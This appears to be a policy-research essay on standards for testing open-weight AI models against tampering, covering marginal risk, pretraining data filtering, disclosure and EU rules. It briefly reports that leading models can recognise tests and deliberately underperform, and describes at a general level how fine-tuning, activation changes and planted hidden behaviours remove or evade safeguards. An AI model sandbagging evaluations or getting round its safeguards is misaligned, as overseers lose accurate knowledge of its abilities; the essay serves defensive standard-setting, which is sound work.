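P passes the worst-case test, since an attacker can already do slightly better with another model. P's safeguard fails because it lowers the score after attack by only one point. Q has a much better safeguard, but an attacker would still gain 10 points from Q's release.

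The gpt-oss study resembles the case of P. The model's refusals disappeared under attack, and OpenAI defended the release by pointing to the limited abilities that remained. Apart from a rough check on data filtering, the study did not measure how much any safeguard had reduced those abilities. OpenAI could therefore cite the study to support releasing the model, but not as evidence that refusal training withstands attack.

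The distinction also matters for a developer's next model. If P's successor is much more capable and has the same safeguard, P's results are no evidence that the safeguard will suppress the new abilities. A developer should report the two results separately, even when the worst-case result alone justifies release.

### Small additions accumulate

Using marginal risk to decide whether to release a model has a weakness, because each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could gradually reach a high or critical level of danger without any single release adding a large amount of risk. They recommended considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. Tse and colleagues raised the same concern and advised developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold.

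Suppose a standard allows any release that scores no more than three points above the best existing open model, which stands at 40:

| Release | Score | Rise over previous best | Rise since the start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 52 | 3 | 12 |

All four pass. After ten such releases, the best open model would score 70, even though no developer had exceeded the limit. Measurement error makes this more likely. Some of the gpt-oss tests had margins of error of several percentage points, so a three-point rise could look like no rise each time.

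Two releases from Thinking Machines show how quickly a baseline can change. The company released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July, and it listed Inkling among the open models for comparison in the new model card. Inkling-Small scored slightly higher than Inkling on several tests, including a software engineering test (80.2% against 77.6%), and its compressed version needs at least 180 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 600 for Inkling. Comparing only the scores would show a small change, even though many more people could afford to run the new model.

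Scaling the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models can create the same problem. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below them. Because the best closed models keep improving, a model that would have needed the most intensive testing in one year could qualify for lighter measures two years later, with the same dangerous abilities. Their framework also has fixed red lines, which would limit this drift if developers apply them to the stripped model.

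### Would refusing one release help?

The usual reply is that withholding one model changes little when equivalent models are available. An attacker who can't download the new model will download another, while hospitals, researchers and small companies lose whatever the new one did better. This is a strong argument when applied to one developer's decision at one time. It depends on the alternatives being equivalent in cost, ease of use and dangerous capabilities, which the developer should have to demonstrate.

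The argument that a model adds little risk compared with other available models is weaker when many developers use it. Two companies preparing similar models could each cite the other's planned release, and both would then publish models that neither could have justified alone. A standard should compare a new model only with models that people can already obtain.

Releasing a model can also help developers build later ones. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training its Inkling model. Withholding one model could therefore slow the development of some later models, though the effect would be small if developers had other good models to use instead.

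Delaying a model's release can be useful even when it doesn't prevent a capability from spreading. In Tse and colleagues' framework, the same model can be too risky at one time and acceptable at another, depending on how well society can withstand the harm. If software companies can repair the flaws a model would find within a few months, releasing it afterwards is safer. The benefit depends on defenders using the time, and on nobody else publishing an equivalent model in the meantime.

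### Keeping a fixed point of comparison

A fixed reference date would show the accumulated change. A standards body would choose a date, record the open models and other tools available then, and compare every later release with both that set and current alternatives. In the table above, the fourth release would still be three points above the best existing model, but its developer would also have to report a 12-point rise since the reference date.

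Open-weight models work well as reference models because testers can store the original files and run them again years later. Testers would need to rerun them because attack methods improve. Suppose the reference model scored 40 in 2025 and scores 46 under the attacks of 2026, while a new model scores 50 under those same attacks. Six points of the ten-point rise come from better attacks and only four from the new model. Closed models are harder to preserve, so their developers would have to keep copies or let testers record detailed results before withdrawing the models.

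Cumulative accounting sets a limit on the total rise. With a limit of 10 points, the first three releases in the table would pass and the fourth would not, even though it adds no more than any of the others. The limit could also encourage developers to rush their models out before others use up the allowance. Refusing the fourth model also protects almost nobody once an equivalent is available.

The cumulative limit would work better as a trigger for review. When the total rise reaches 10 points, the standards body would examine whether defences have kept up, whether the tests still measure real danger, and whether the permitted increase per release should shrink. A separate absolute ceiling would cover abilities too dangerous to release even if each step towards them was small. Developers could still use marginal risk to compare a release with its alternatives, but only below that ceiling.

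## A full test case: removing hazardous training data

Data filtering has the best published results of any safeguard against fine-tuning. The main study of it, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., ICLR 2026), gives enough detail to check it against each item a standard would specify. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same design and the same amount of text. Only the filtering differed, so they could attribute gaps in the models' knowledge to the filter.

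### Finding the documents

The main training used about 410 million web documents, and a shorter final phase used about 89 million more, with a larger share of scientific papers. Reading all of this with a large language model would take too much computation, so the researchers screened it in two stages:

1. **Keyword list.** A language model picked out technical terms from about 15,000 expert-selected papers related to biological threats, which produced a list of 6,178 terms. A simple program then searched every document for them. About 91% of documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
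2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to be hazardous. The researchers rejected documents above a chosen threshold.

They mainly tested two versions. The "strong" filter skipped the second stage and rejected every document with two or more listed terms. The "weak" filter did the same in the main training but used the classifier in the final phase. To make up for the missing text, they trained the filtered models on some of the remaining documents more than once.

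Screening all the text in both stages added 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model, and the weak filter added 0.61%. About two-thirds of the 0.83% came from preparing examples for the classifier. The main expense is training from scratch, which took about five days on 128 GPUs for each model. The project's computing contract came to $476,000. Developers must filter data before training, whereas they can add circuit breaking to a finished model. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

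### Harmless documents lost

The strong filter rejected 8.42% of the main training documents, or about 34.5 million, most of which were probably harmless. Another version of the filter used both stages and rejected only documents that the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be hazardous. It removed 0.94%, about a ninth as many.

The weak filter's classifier rejected every document it rated above about 1%, including a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament cancelled during the pandemic, a news report on oil prices that mentioned Covid, and a programmer's question about disguising source code.

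On a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch. The researchers did not measure error rates on the real training text, which was unlabelled. The classifier learned only from English text, whereas many large models train on dozens of languages.

### Scores before any attack

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the WMDP biosecurity questions, but first dropped 405 that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model finds most likely. Random guessing scores 25% on both. The percentages below are for the models before any attack:

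| Model | Biosecurity, options shown | Biosecurity, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. The researchers checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen too few multiple-choice questions. Extra practice with the format raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each, so the gap between them probably reflects a real difference in knowledge.

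The strong filter reduced general ability slightly, by 1.7 points on MMLU, and the weak one had almost no effect. O'Brien and colleagues also tested school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with the filtered material. A vaccine researcher would care most about those two subjects, so the tests did not measure the effect on the users who could lose the most from filtering.

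The study compared filtering with two defences that developers add after training. One was circuit breaking, and the other combined it with latent adversarial training, which trains the model to withstand changes to its activations meant to bring out unwanted behaviour. The researchers left out TAR because it takes a lot of computation and outside testers had found it fragile. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering with the options shown and slightly worse with them hidden, so testing the models only as released would have given no reason to prefer filtering.

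### What fine-tuning restored

Filtering withstood fine-tuning better than circuit breaking did. Every model's biosecurity score rose in the four attacks described earlier, which trained the models on specialist papers for 10,000 steps, two with full fine-tuning and two with parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of training, while the filtered models remained "noticeably worse" to the end. The paper plots these results but does not give the final scores as numbers. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

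The UK AI Security Institute called filtering "over 10x more effective" than defences added later, based on how much fine-tuning a safeguard withstands. Previous defences had failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one after 10,000. If a previous defence lasted 500 steps, filtering lasted at least 20 times as long. The true ratio could be higher because the attack stopped before the filtered models caught up.

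The figure does not mean that filtering leaves a tenth of the knowledge or makes an attack ten times as expensive. The extra steps cost only tens of dollars in computing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, and they expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and document collections cost more than $200,000, so they infer that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data.

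The result also depends on the pass mark. The researchers counted a filtered model as tamper-resistant if it still scored below the unfiltered one after the attack. If they had required its score to stay at its release level, both filters would have failed.

Their search for strong attacks was also limited. They say they tuned the attacks but report one learning rate for all four runs, and they plot the average instead of the worst result. In a side experiment, they found that starting with smaller steps made attacks slightly more successful, as Qi and colleagues had found with TAR. The rescaling experiment described earlier also suggests that a different attack might have restored more knowledge.

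The filtered models were vulnerable to more than fine-tuning. When the researchers disturbed the models' internal activations, the models did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, but not when the answer options were hidden. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts containing 16 worked examples.

### When the attacker supplies the text

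O'Brien and colleagues tested what filtered models can do when an attacker or a search tool supplies the missing text. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of specialist biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one.

The filtered models with circuit breaking answered badly even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the defences held once the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the summaries. Anyone who has the papers can carry out both parts of this attack, since the same papers can serve as training data and as reference material.

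In the 2025 paper, the researchers played down the danger from search tools because a person who can find a document with one can read it without a model's help. O'Brien (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong, now thinks this argument relied too much on the chatbots of the time. He knows how to program and still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments, so a model can be useful even to someone who already has the information. He worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" and considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight safety.

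Testers should therefore evaluate a filtered model with relevant documents in its prompt, both before and after fine-tuning. They should compare the results with what a person can do with the same documents but no model.

### Why gpt-oss gave a different answer

OpenAI also reduced the biology data used to train gpt-oss but found no clear effect. Wallace and colleagues report that the company reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as expected from its general ability.

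Dropping a random half of a dataset is much less effective at removing a fact than filtering out nearly everything on its subject. Suppose a fact appears in 20 documents. A filter that catches each one with 98% probability, independently of the others, will remove all 20 about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Dropping half of the documents at random will remove all 20 about once in a million times (0.5²⁰), and the model may still learn the fact from the ten or so that typically remain.

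The comparison was also less controlled than O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, because gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in other ways that affect their knowledge of biology. Casper and colleagues conclude that success may depend on the details of the filtering, which developers rarely publish. The result shows that a developer cannot claim protection just because it filtered its data. It would also have to report how much it removed and test what the model still knows.

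Wallace and colleagues suggest a more reassuring reading of their result, that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing biology. If so, it is because the model already contained most of that information.

### Fields, narrow topics and behaviours

Casper and colleagues find that filtering out a whole scientific or engineering field gives more durable protection than filtering out a narrow topic within it. A plausible reason is that a model can piece together the narrow topic from the rest of the field, which remains in the training data.

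O'Brien and colleagues tested how filtering affects simple behaviours, such as willingness to help with harmful requests, by comparing two models with 1.7 billion parameters. One had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and prompts containing examples of harmful answers succeeded against it considerably more often. The researchers suggest that filtering works better for detailed scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small set of documents a filter can find, whereas a model needs no precise facts to insult someone or agree to a request. Their evidence comes from small models.

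Cybersecurity is harder still, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A programmer fixing a security flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem, and the first large attempt to deal with it had modest results.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about three trillion parameters. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related training data while trying to keep general programming skills, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Its failure rate was twice as high, but it still beat its predecessor. ABC Color's *La china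 Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified the figures.

Moonshot also filtered at a later stage than O'Brien and colleagues. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it removed the material from the middle phase of training and from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning. If the first phase still contained similar text, the model may have knowledge that its score doesn't reflect, and fine-tuning could bring it out. The published scores are for the model as Moonshot trained it, so they are not evidence of tamper resistance.

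### Other tests of filtering

Anthropic obtained results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the company's filtering reduced harmful capabilities while keeping useful ones. This supports the finding that filtering limits what a model learns, but how well the model resists an attacker is a separate question.

Rathi and Radford (2026) studied filtering in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that they too found filtering harder to undo than defences added after training. Filtering also reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. This is encouraging, but very capable models might work out the missing knowledge from the remaining data, and tests on models this small cannot show whether they would.

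The same paper describes filtering as the usual safeguard for biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Researchers did not yet know how well these exclusions resist tampering or whether model size affects that resistance.

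Filtering may also become more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, which could spare the harmless parts of a document. The paper argues that a developer could afford to train the removed material back into a restricted version for trusted users, while an attacker would find this quite expensive. For an open-weight model, that argument depends on how much an attacker is willing to spend.

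O'Brien and colleagues tried to go beyond filtering by adding deliberately false biology to the final training phase, expecting it to make their models harder to attack. It slowed fine-tuning slightly on one test, but often raised the filtered models' biosecurity scores, perhaps because even false text made them more familiar with the subject.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with medical knowledge. They filtered the data and added steps during the main training that raised the model's error on medical text. To match an unfiltered model's error, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as one trained with filtering alone. However, these are the designers' own results, on a small model and a harmless stand-in subject. Outside testers should also attack rescaled versions of the model.

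### The specification filled in

The table applies the items of a standard to *Deep Ignorance*. The entries under "Tested" come from the study itself.

| Item | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone with two GPUs, working software and a ready-made collection of specialist papers | A well-resourced team, or an attacker who has to collect the papers |
| Changes allowed | Full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, on specialist and on harmless text; changed activations; worked examples or documents in the prompt; fine-tuning combined with documents | Pruning, merging, quantization and distillation; a live search tool; rescaled weights, which outsiders tried later in short runs |
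| Effort | Up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Longer attacks, or more data |
| Search | Four fine-tuning runs per model, reported as an average | A published sweep, the worst single run, or an attack kept secret from the designers |
| Outcome | Biosecurity questions, with options shown and hidden | Written answers, laboratory tasks, or help to real people |
| Cost | Computation for filtering; general knowledge, reasoning and basic biology | Virology and medical genetics as legitimate subjects; how well the model learns them from harmless fine-tuning |
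| Baseline | The same model without filtering; two defences added after training; six other open models, as released | Those open models with safeguards removed; people using web search alone |

The baseline row limits what the study can show about added risk. On the full set of biosecurity questions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72%, compared with 53% for the unfiltered model and about 40% for the filtered ones. An attacker could have done better by downloading Llama, so filtering these particular models prevented little harm. The researchers used the models as an experiment and did not present them as competitive products.

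The narrowest claim the evidence supports is that, in English-language models with 6.9 billion parameters, filtering kept average scores on biosecurity questions below those of an unfiltered model during fine-tuning on specialist papers for up to 10,000 steps. The claim holds for the weights as released, and only if the attacker does not also put the relevant text in the prompt.

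## Who tests, what is reported and how results decide a release

O'Brien and colleagues published the filters, attack budget and successful attacks from *Deep Ignorance*, so readers can work out what they tested. Developers of popular open-weight models rarely publish as much. Casper and colleagues selected the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released general-purpose models in 2025. They checked the documentation for each organisation's most downloaded model as of mid-October for any mention of five kinds of safety measure.

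Six of the ten developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, with descriptions ranging from a few sentences (Alibaba's Qwen3) to a full section (IBM's Granite 3.3). Only OpenAI reported a tampering test, for gpt-oss. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods for tracing copies of a model. The survey also covered image and video generators that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Two developers of these generators briefly mentioned data selection, and none reported any of the other measures.

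Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may use a measure without mentioning it. The survey also did not assess how well any measure worked, so a mention proves little. Some of the data selection it counted took place late in training, but filtering seems to protect a model best when it covers the main training.

### Releases since the survey

Thinking Machines and Z.AI have since done things that the survey found rarely or not at all. In July 2026, Thinking Machines reported a fine-tuning study of Inkling and Inkling-Small, so gpt-oss is no longer the only prominent open-weight model with a published account of such a test. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. This was the position in early October 2026:

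| Model | Release | Tampering test before release | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Yes, with scores | No mention |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 15 July 2026 | Yes, but no scores in the model card | Early access for outside testers only |
| Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | 30 July 2026 | Yes, but no scores in the model card | Preview first, then weights |
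| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | August 2026 | Unchecked | Yes |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), Muse Glimmer (Meta), Mistral Large 4 (Mistral), Nemotron models (NVIDIA) | 2026 | Unchecked | Unchecked |

"Unchecked" leaves open whether the developer ran or published a test. The preview of Inkling-Small was short. Axios reported on 15 July that the company would release the weights after testing, and they appeared 15 days later.

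The safety scores that developers publish mostly describe unaltered models. In the Inkling model card, Thinking Machines compares nine open and closed models on StrongREJECT, where a higher score apparently means a safer model. All nine score between 98.0% and 99.8%, so a buyer who saw only these results would think the models were about equally safe. On FORTRESS, which includes requests designed to get past refusals, scores range from 36.0% to 96.0%, and Inkling scores 78.0%. Neither test involves changing the weights, so neither measures how long a model's refusals last under fine-tuning.

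### What others need to repeat a test

The UK AI Security Institute has written an example checklist of questions for summarising how a developer managed the risks of an open-weight release. A summary helps readers judge a release, but another laboratory needs more detail to repeat a tampering test, and some of that detail would also help an attacker. A standard could therefore divide the report in two:

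| Item | Public report | Vetted testers only |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact file tested, and how it differs from the released one | Versions from during training |
| Attack | Type of change, effort per run, number of runs, range of settings searched | Code and the settings that worked |
| Data | Subject, amount and general source | The harmful examples |
| Scoring | Tests, judge, every score with its margin of error | Dangerous questions and the model's answers |
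| Decision | Threshold, baselines, and the date the developer fixed them | Scenarios that reveal gaps in society's defences |

The first row matters because a small change can make a file behave differently, so a test report on the original file does not show how an altered one would behave. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for businesses that use open-weight models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that they advise checking a file's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour, to confirm that it is the file its developer published. The article also describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a hidden behaviour by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

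Secrecy also makes results harder to check. Because TAR's designers had published their code, Qi and colleagues could show that early claims for it were too strong. If developers could withhold every detail of an attack by calling it dangerous, nobody could check whether the attack was any good. Withholding makes most sense for a new method or a specialist dataset, and least for an ordinary fine-tuning run that any competent programmer could set up. Whenever details are withheld, a second laboratory should receive them and publish whether it got the same result.

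The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of a European code for developers of general-purpose AI ("GPAI"), normally allows a developer to delay publication of an outside evaluator's findings for no more than 30 business days. It allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The operator of a closed model can use the delay to fix the flaw, but after an open-weight release it mainly gives defenders time to prepare. Before release, a developer could use the delay to prevent the harm altogether by holding back the weights until it has dealt with the findings.

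### Who runs the tests

Designers have repeatedly overestimated their own defences, so people who gain nothing from a good result need to run at least part of the test. Thinking Machines reported more outside testing than most developers of open-weight models, but its own staff ran the fine-tuning study, the test most relevant to tampering.

Signatories to the European code must have independent evaluators test their models unless one of two exemptions applies, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer can qualify by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that the developer could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption could save money on minor updates, but it would be risky if developers compared only the models' scores as released, since two models can refuse equally often and differ greatly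 in how easily someone can remove the refusals.

Signatories also agree to give outside evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. This is valuable for closed models, but evaluators of open-weight models need the same access before release, because once the weights are public, attackers can start work on the same day as the evaluators.

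Evaluators also need legal protection. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in the way of testing their safeguards. The Code addresses part of this problem. Its signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential data. They also promise not to train their models on an evaluator's tests without permission.

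An evaluator who depends on a developer for future work also has a financial reason to go easy on it. A standards body could reduce this pressure by collecting fees from developers and assigning the evaluators. Finding enough evaluators may be harder. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the U.S. AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that developers may lack the specialist expertise to assess some risks, and that others closely guard information about weapons. A government laboratory may be the only place where biologists can test the most sensitive tasks directly.

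### Gaming the test

Casper and colleagues warn that without shared tampering tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Shared tests would not remove that incentive, since developers could still train their models against the published attacks.

Developers could also hire several testing teams and publish only the most favourable report. Suppose each team independently has a 60% chance of breaking a safeguard. If a developer hires four teams, the chance that at least one fails to break it is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they begin. A standard could require developers to register every tampering test in advance and account for each one in the final report, including those they stopped early.

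A model may distort its own test results. Tse and colleagues report that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately underperformed would look safer than it is, and removing its refusals might not change that. Training the model to succeed at the task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, may reveal more of its abilities. The second edition of the *Singapore Consensus*, an international agenda for AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), calls for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

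### When to test again

Tse and colleagues recommend re-testing the affected parts of a model whenever its developer materially changes its training data, post-training, architecture, tools or abilities as an agent. A change in the release method also counts. A developer who offers a model through an API and later publishes the weights can't rely on the earlier results, because API users could not tamper with the model.

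A test result can also go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers get better software. In late 2025, for example, a new tool let people remove a model's refusals with a single command. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise businesses to watch for new variants of a model, changes to the sites that distribute it, new ways of misusing it and newly reported flaws. Developers could use the same list to decide when to repeat a tampering test. Test reports could also include an expiry date, so that nobody cites them years later as evidence that a model resists current attacks.

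Re-testing after release can still give hosting sites a reason to stop distributing a file, businesses a reason to add protections, and the developer a reason to publish a safer replacement. It also shows how far the original results understated what attackers could do, which helps in setting the safety margin for the next model.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding law and treats some open models more leniently than closed ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, free, open-source models are exempt from the Code's documentation commitments unless they pose a systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful general-purpose models. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that few models have met the criteria so far. Tse and colleagues write that developers of openly licensed models in this category must evaluate them, run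 adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

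Signatories to the Code commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model. This could be a strict condition for open-weight models, because a developer whose model would be acceptable only with its refusals intact would struggle to meet it.

But the wording leaves the developer to decide what "sufficiently" means. The measure sets no attack budget, number of runs or pass mark. One signatory could run a ten-minute attack and another a month-long one, and both could claim to have followed the measure. A technical standard could define the term, and regulators could then refer to the standard without writing the details into law.

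The Code is more specific about the release decision. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the remaining risk and describes the conditions under which the justification would fail. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. If they do not, or if they expect the risk to become unacceptable soon, the options include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, though open weights cannot realistically be recalled.

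People who alter a model may also have duties. Latham & Watkins explain that a business that fine-tunes a model can become a provider under the Act, but only for its own changes. Tse and colleagues add that the changes must significantly affect the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. A company that accidentally weakens a powerful model's safeguards could therefore be responsible for the result, though most ordinary fine-tuning presumably falls well below this threshold.

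### Voluntary guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guide is voluntary as well, and the January 2025 version is a second draft for public comment. It takes its definition of a dangerous model from an executive order by President Biden. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, notes that President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The draft is therefore useful as a source of ideas but weak evidence of current US policy.

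The definition suits open weights well because it covers both models that show dangerous abilities and models that someone could easily modify to show them. A developer therefore can't avoid it by adding refusals that are easy to remove. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also asks developers to consider a model's marginal risk. It describes current safeguards as often brittle and says that few techniques can show whether they are adequate under real-world conditions. Its example of brittleness is a reworded prompt, a much weaker attack than fine-tuning.

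The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases." It rates training data selection and audits with full access to the model as the two most important measures available. It has also published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. Developers are not required to follow any of this advice.

Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote their guidance for businesses that receive a model. They warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing the model can weaken its protections while leaving its ordinary performance intact. They recommend layers of protection that a business can update quickly, such as filters on requests and replies.

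In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users about the risks they take on. Tse and colleagues cite this advice to support their own framework. Telling users about risks helps those who mean well, but a list of prohibited uses is hard to enforce when people run the model on their own machines.

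None of these documents contains a complete tampering test, and research agendas still treat the subject as unfinished. Bengio and colleagues list pre-release testing for deliberate harmful retraining among the priorities for open-weight safety. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to their agenda, which they describe as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document. The agenda shows that many experts want such tests but don't consider the methods settled.

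### Green, yellow and red

Tse and colleagues come closest to a decision rule. Their framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI places each model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that people have stripped of safeguards or trained to do harm | Release the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and hosting sites | Restrict the release or proceed in stages |
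| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm in a particular field | Suspend or postpone release |

The condition for green assumes that attackers will tamper with the model, so a model with easily removed refusals can still qualify. A more capable model might reach green only because a durable safeguard, such as careful data filtering, limits what an attacker can extract, and the decision then depends entirely on the tampering test.

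The yellow zone is the hardest to adapt to open weights. Its usual measures, such as customer checks and filters, depend on control that the developer gives up by publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend intermediate forms of release instead, such as access for vetted researchers or downloads for approved users. They also want developers to report more uncertainty about the remaining risk than for a model behind an API.

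Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example. Citing the model's potential for both misuse and beneficial use, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so this is a developer's description of its own release. Tse and colleagues do not say what the partners found, whether anyone tested the model under fine-tuning, or what result would have stopped Z.AI from publishing the weights.

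A staged release tests a model's safety only if the developer commits in advance to findings that would halt the release. If the developer has already decided to publish the weights, the earlier stages just delay publication. Thinking Machines describes a similar principle, in which each stage widens access only when the evidence supports it. It also acknowledges that defenders need access to capable models to prepare for them, but that each expansion of access includes more people who might misuse them.

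Early stages also can't show what a patient attacker will do with the weights. Developers can see what people ask a model to do through an API and how they adapt it through a fine-tuning service, but someone planning to misuse the weights has good reason to wait for the final stage, when the developer can no longer watch. Developers still have to simulate tampering themselves before then.

### From a score to a zone

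The framework sets no numerical thresholds. Tse and colleagues prefer an overall judgement based on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can withstand the harm. Judgement makes sense here because the same abilities are more dangerous in a country with poor defences. But it makes decisions hard to check, because two developers with the same test results could choose different zones and both defend their choice.

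A standard could set a numerical threshold for at least what the model can do. Suppose it scores models from 0 to 100 on a set of dangerous tasks and places a stripped model in the green zone if its true score is below 40. Testers attack the model, and the highest score they measure is 36. Because of measurement error, the true score could still be above 40.

How much room to leave depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the true score is above the line. If wrongly releasing the model would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly holding it back, then release has the lower expected cost only when

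20 × p < 1 × (1 − p), so p < 1/21, or about 4.8%

If the measurement has a standard error of 4 points, and errors follow a bell curve, the measured score has to be about 6.7 points below the line to pass. The pass mark is then 33.3, so the model that scored 36 goes into the yellow zone. If a wrongful release would be 100 times as harmful, the pass mark falls to 30.7. Releasing weights is irreversible, which is a reason to use a high ratio.

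This margin covers only random error, but testers may also have missed the strongest attack. If later attacks on similar models typically raised scores by another five points, the pass mark at the 20-to-1 ratio should fall from 33.3 to 28.3. Signatories to the Code must likewise include a safety margin that allows for weak testing, the past accuracy of similar assessments and people getting around the safeguards.

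The numbers 40 and 20 are invented, and no published evidence yet supports real ones. To set them, researchers would need to know how scores relate to practical help, which trials with human participants are meant to measure. Bengio and colleagues include practical thresholds for unacceptable risk in their research agenda for biology and chemistry. Until researchers establish the link between scores and practical help, a score works better as a minimum requirement than as a complete rule. A bad score could automatically move a model into a stricter zone, but a developer who wanted a more lenient zone than the score indicated would have to publish its reasons and have outsiders review them.

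Someone also has to choose the line and the cost ratio. Under the Code, each signatory defines its own risk levels, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Developers know their models best, but they gain from a release and other people bear much of the harm. Özcan and colleagues write that when companies make the choice themselves, one can publish, with little evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

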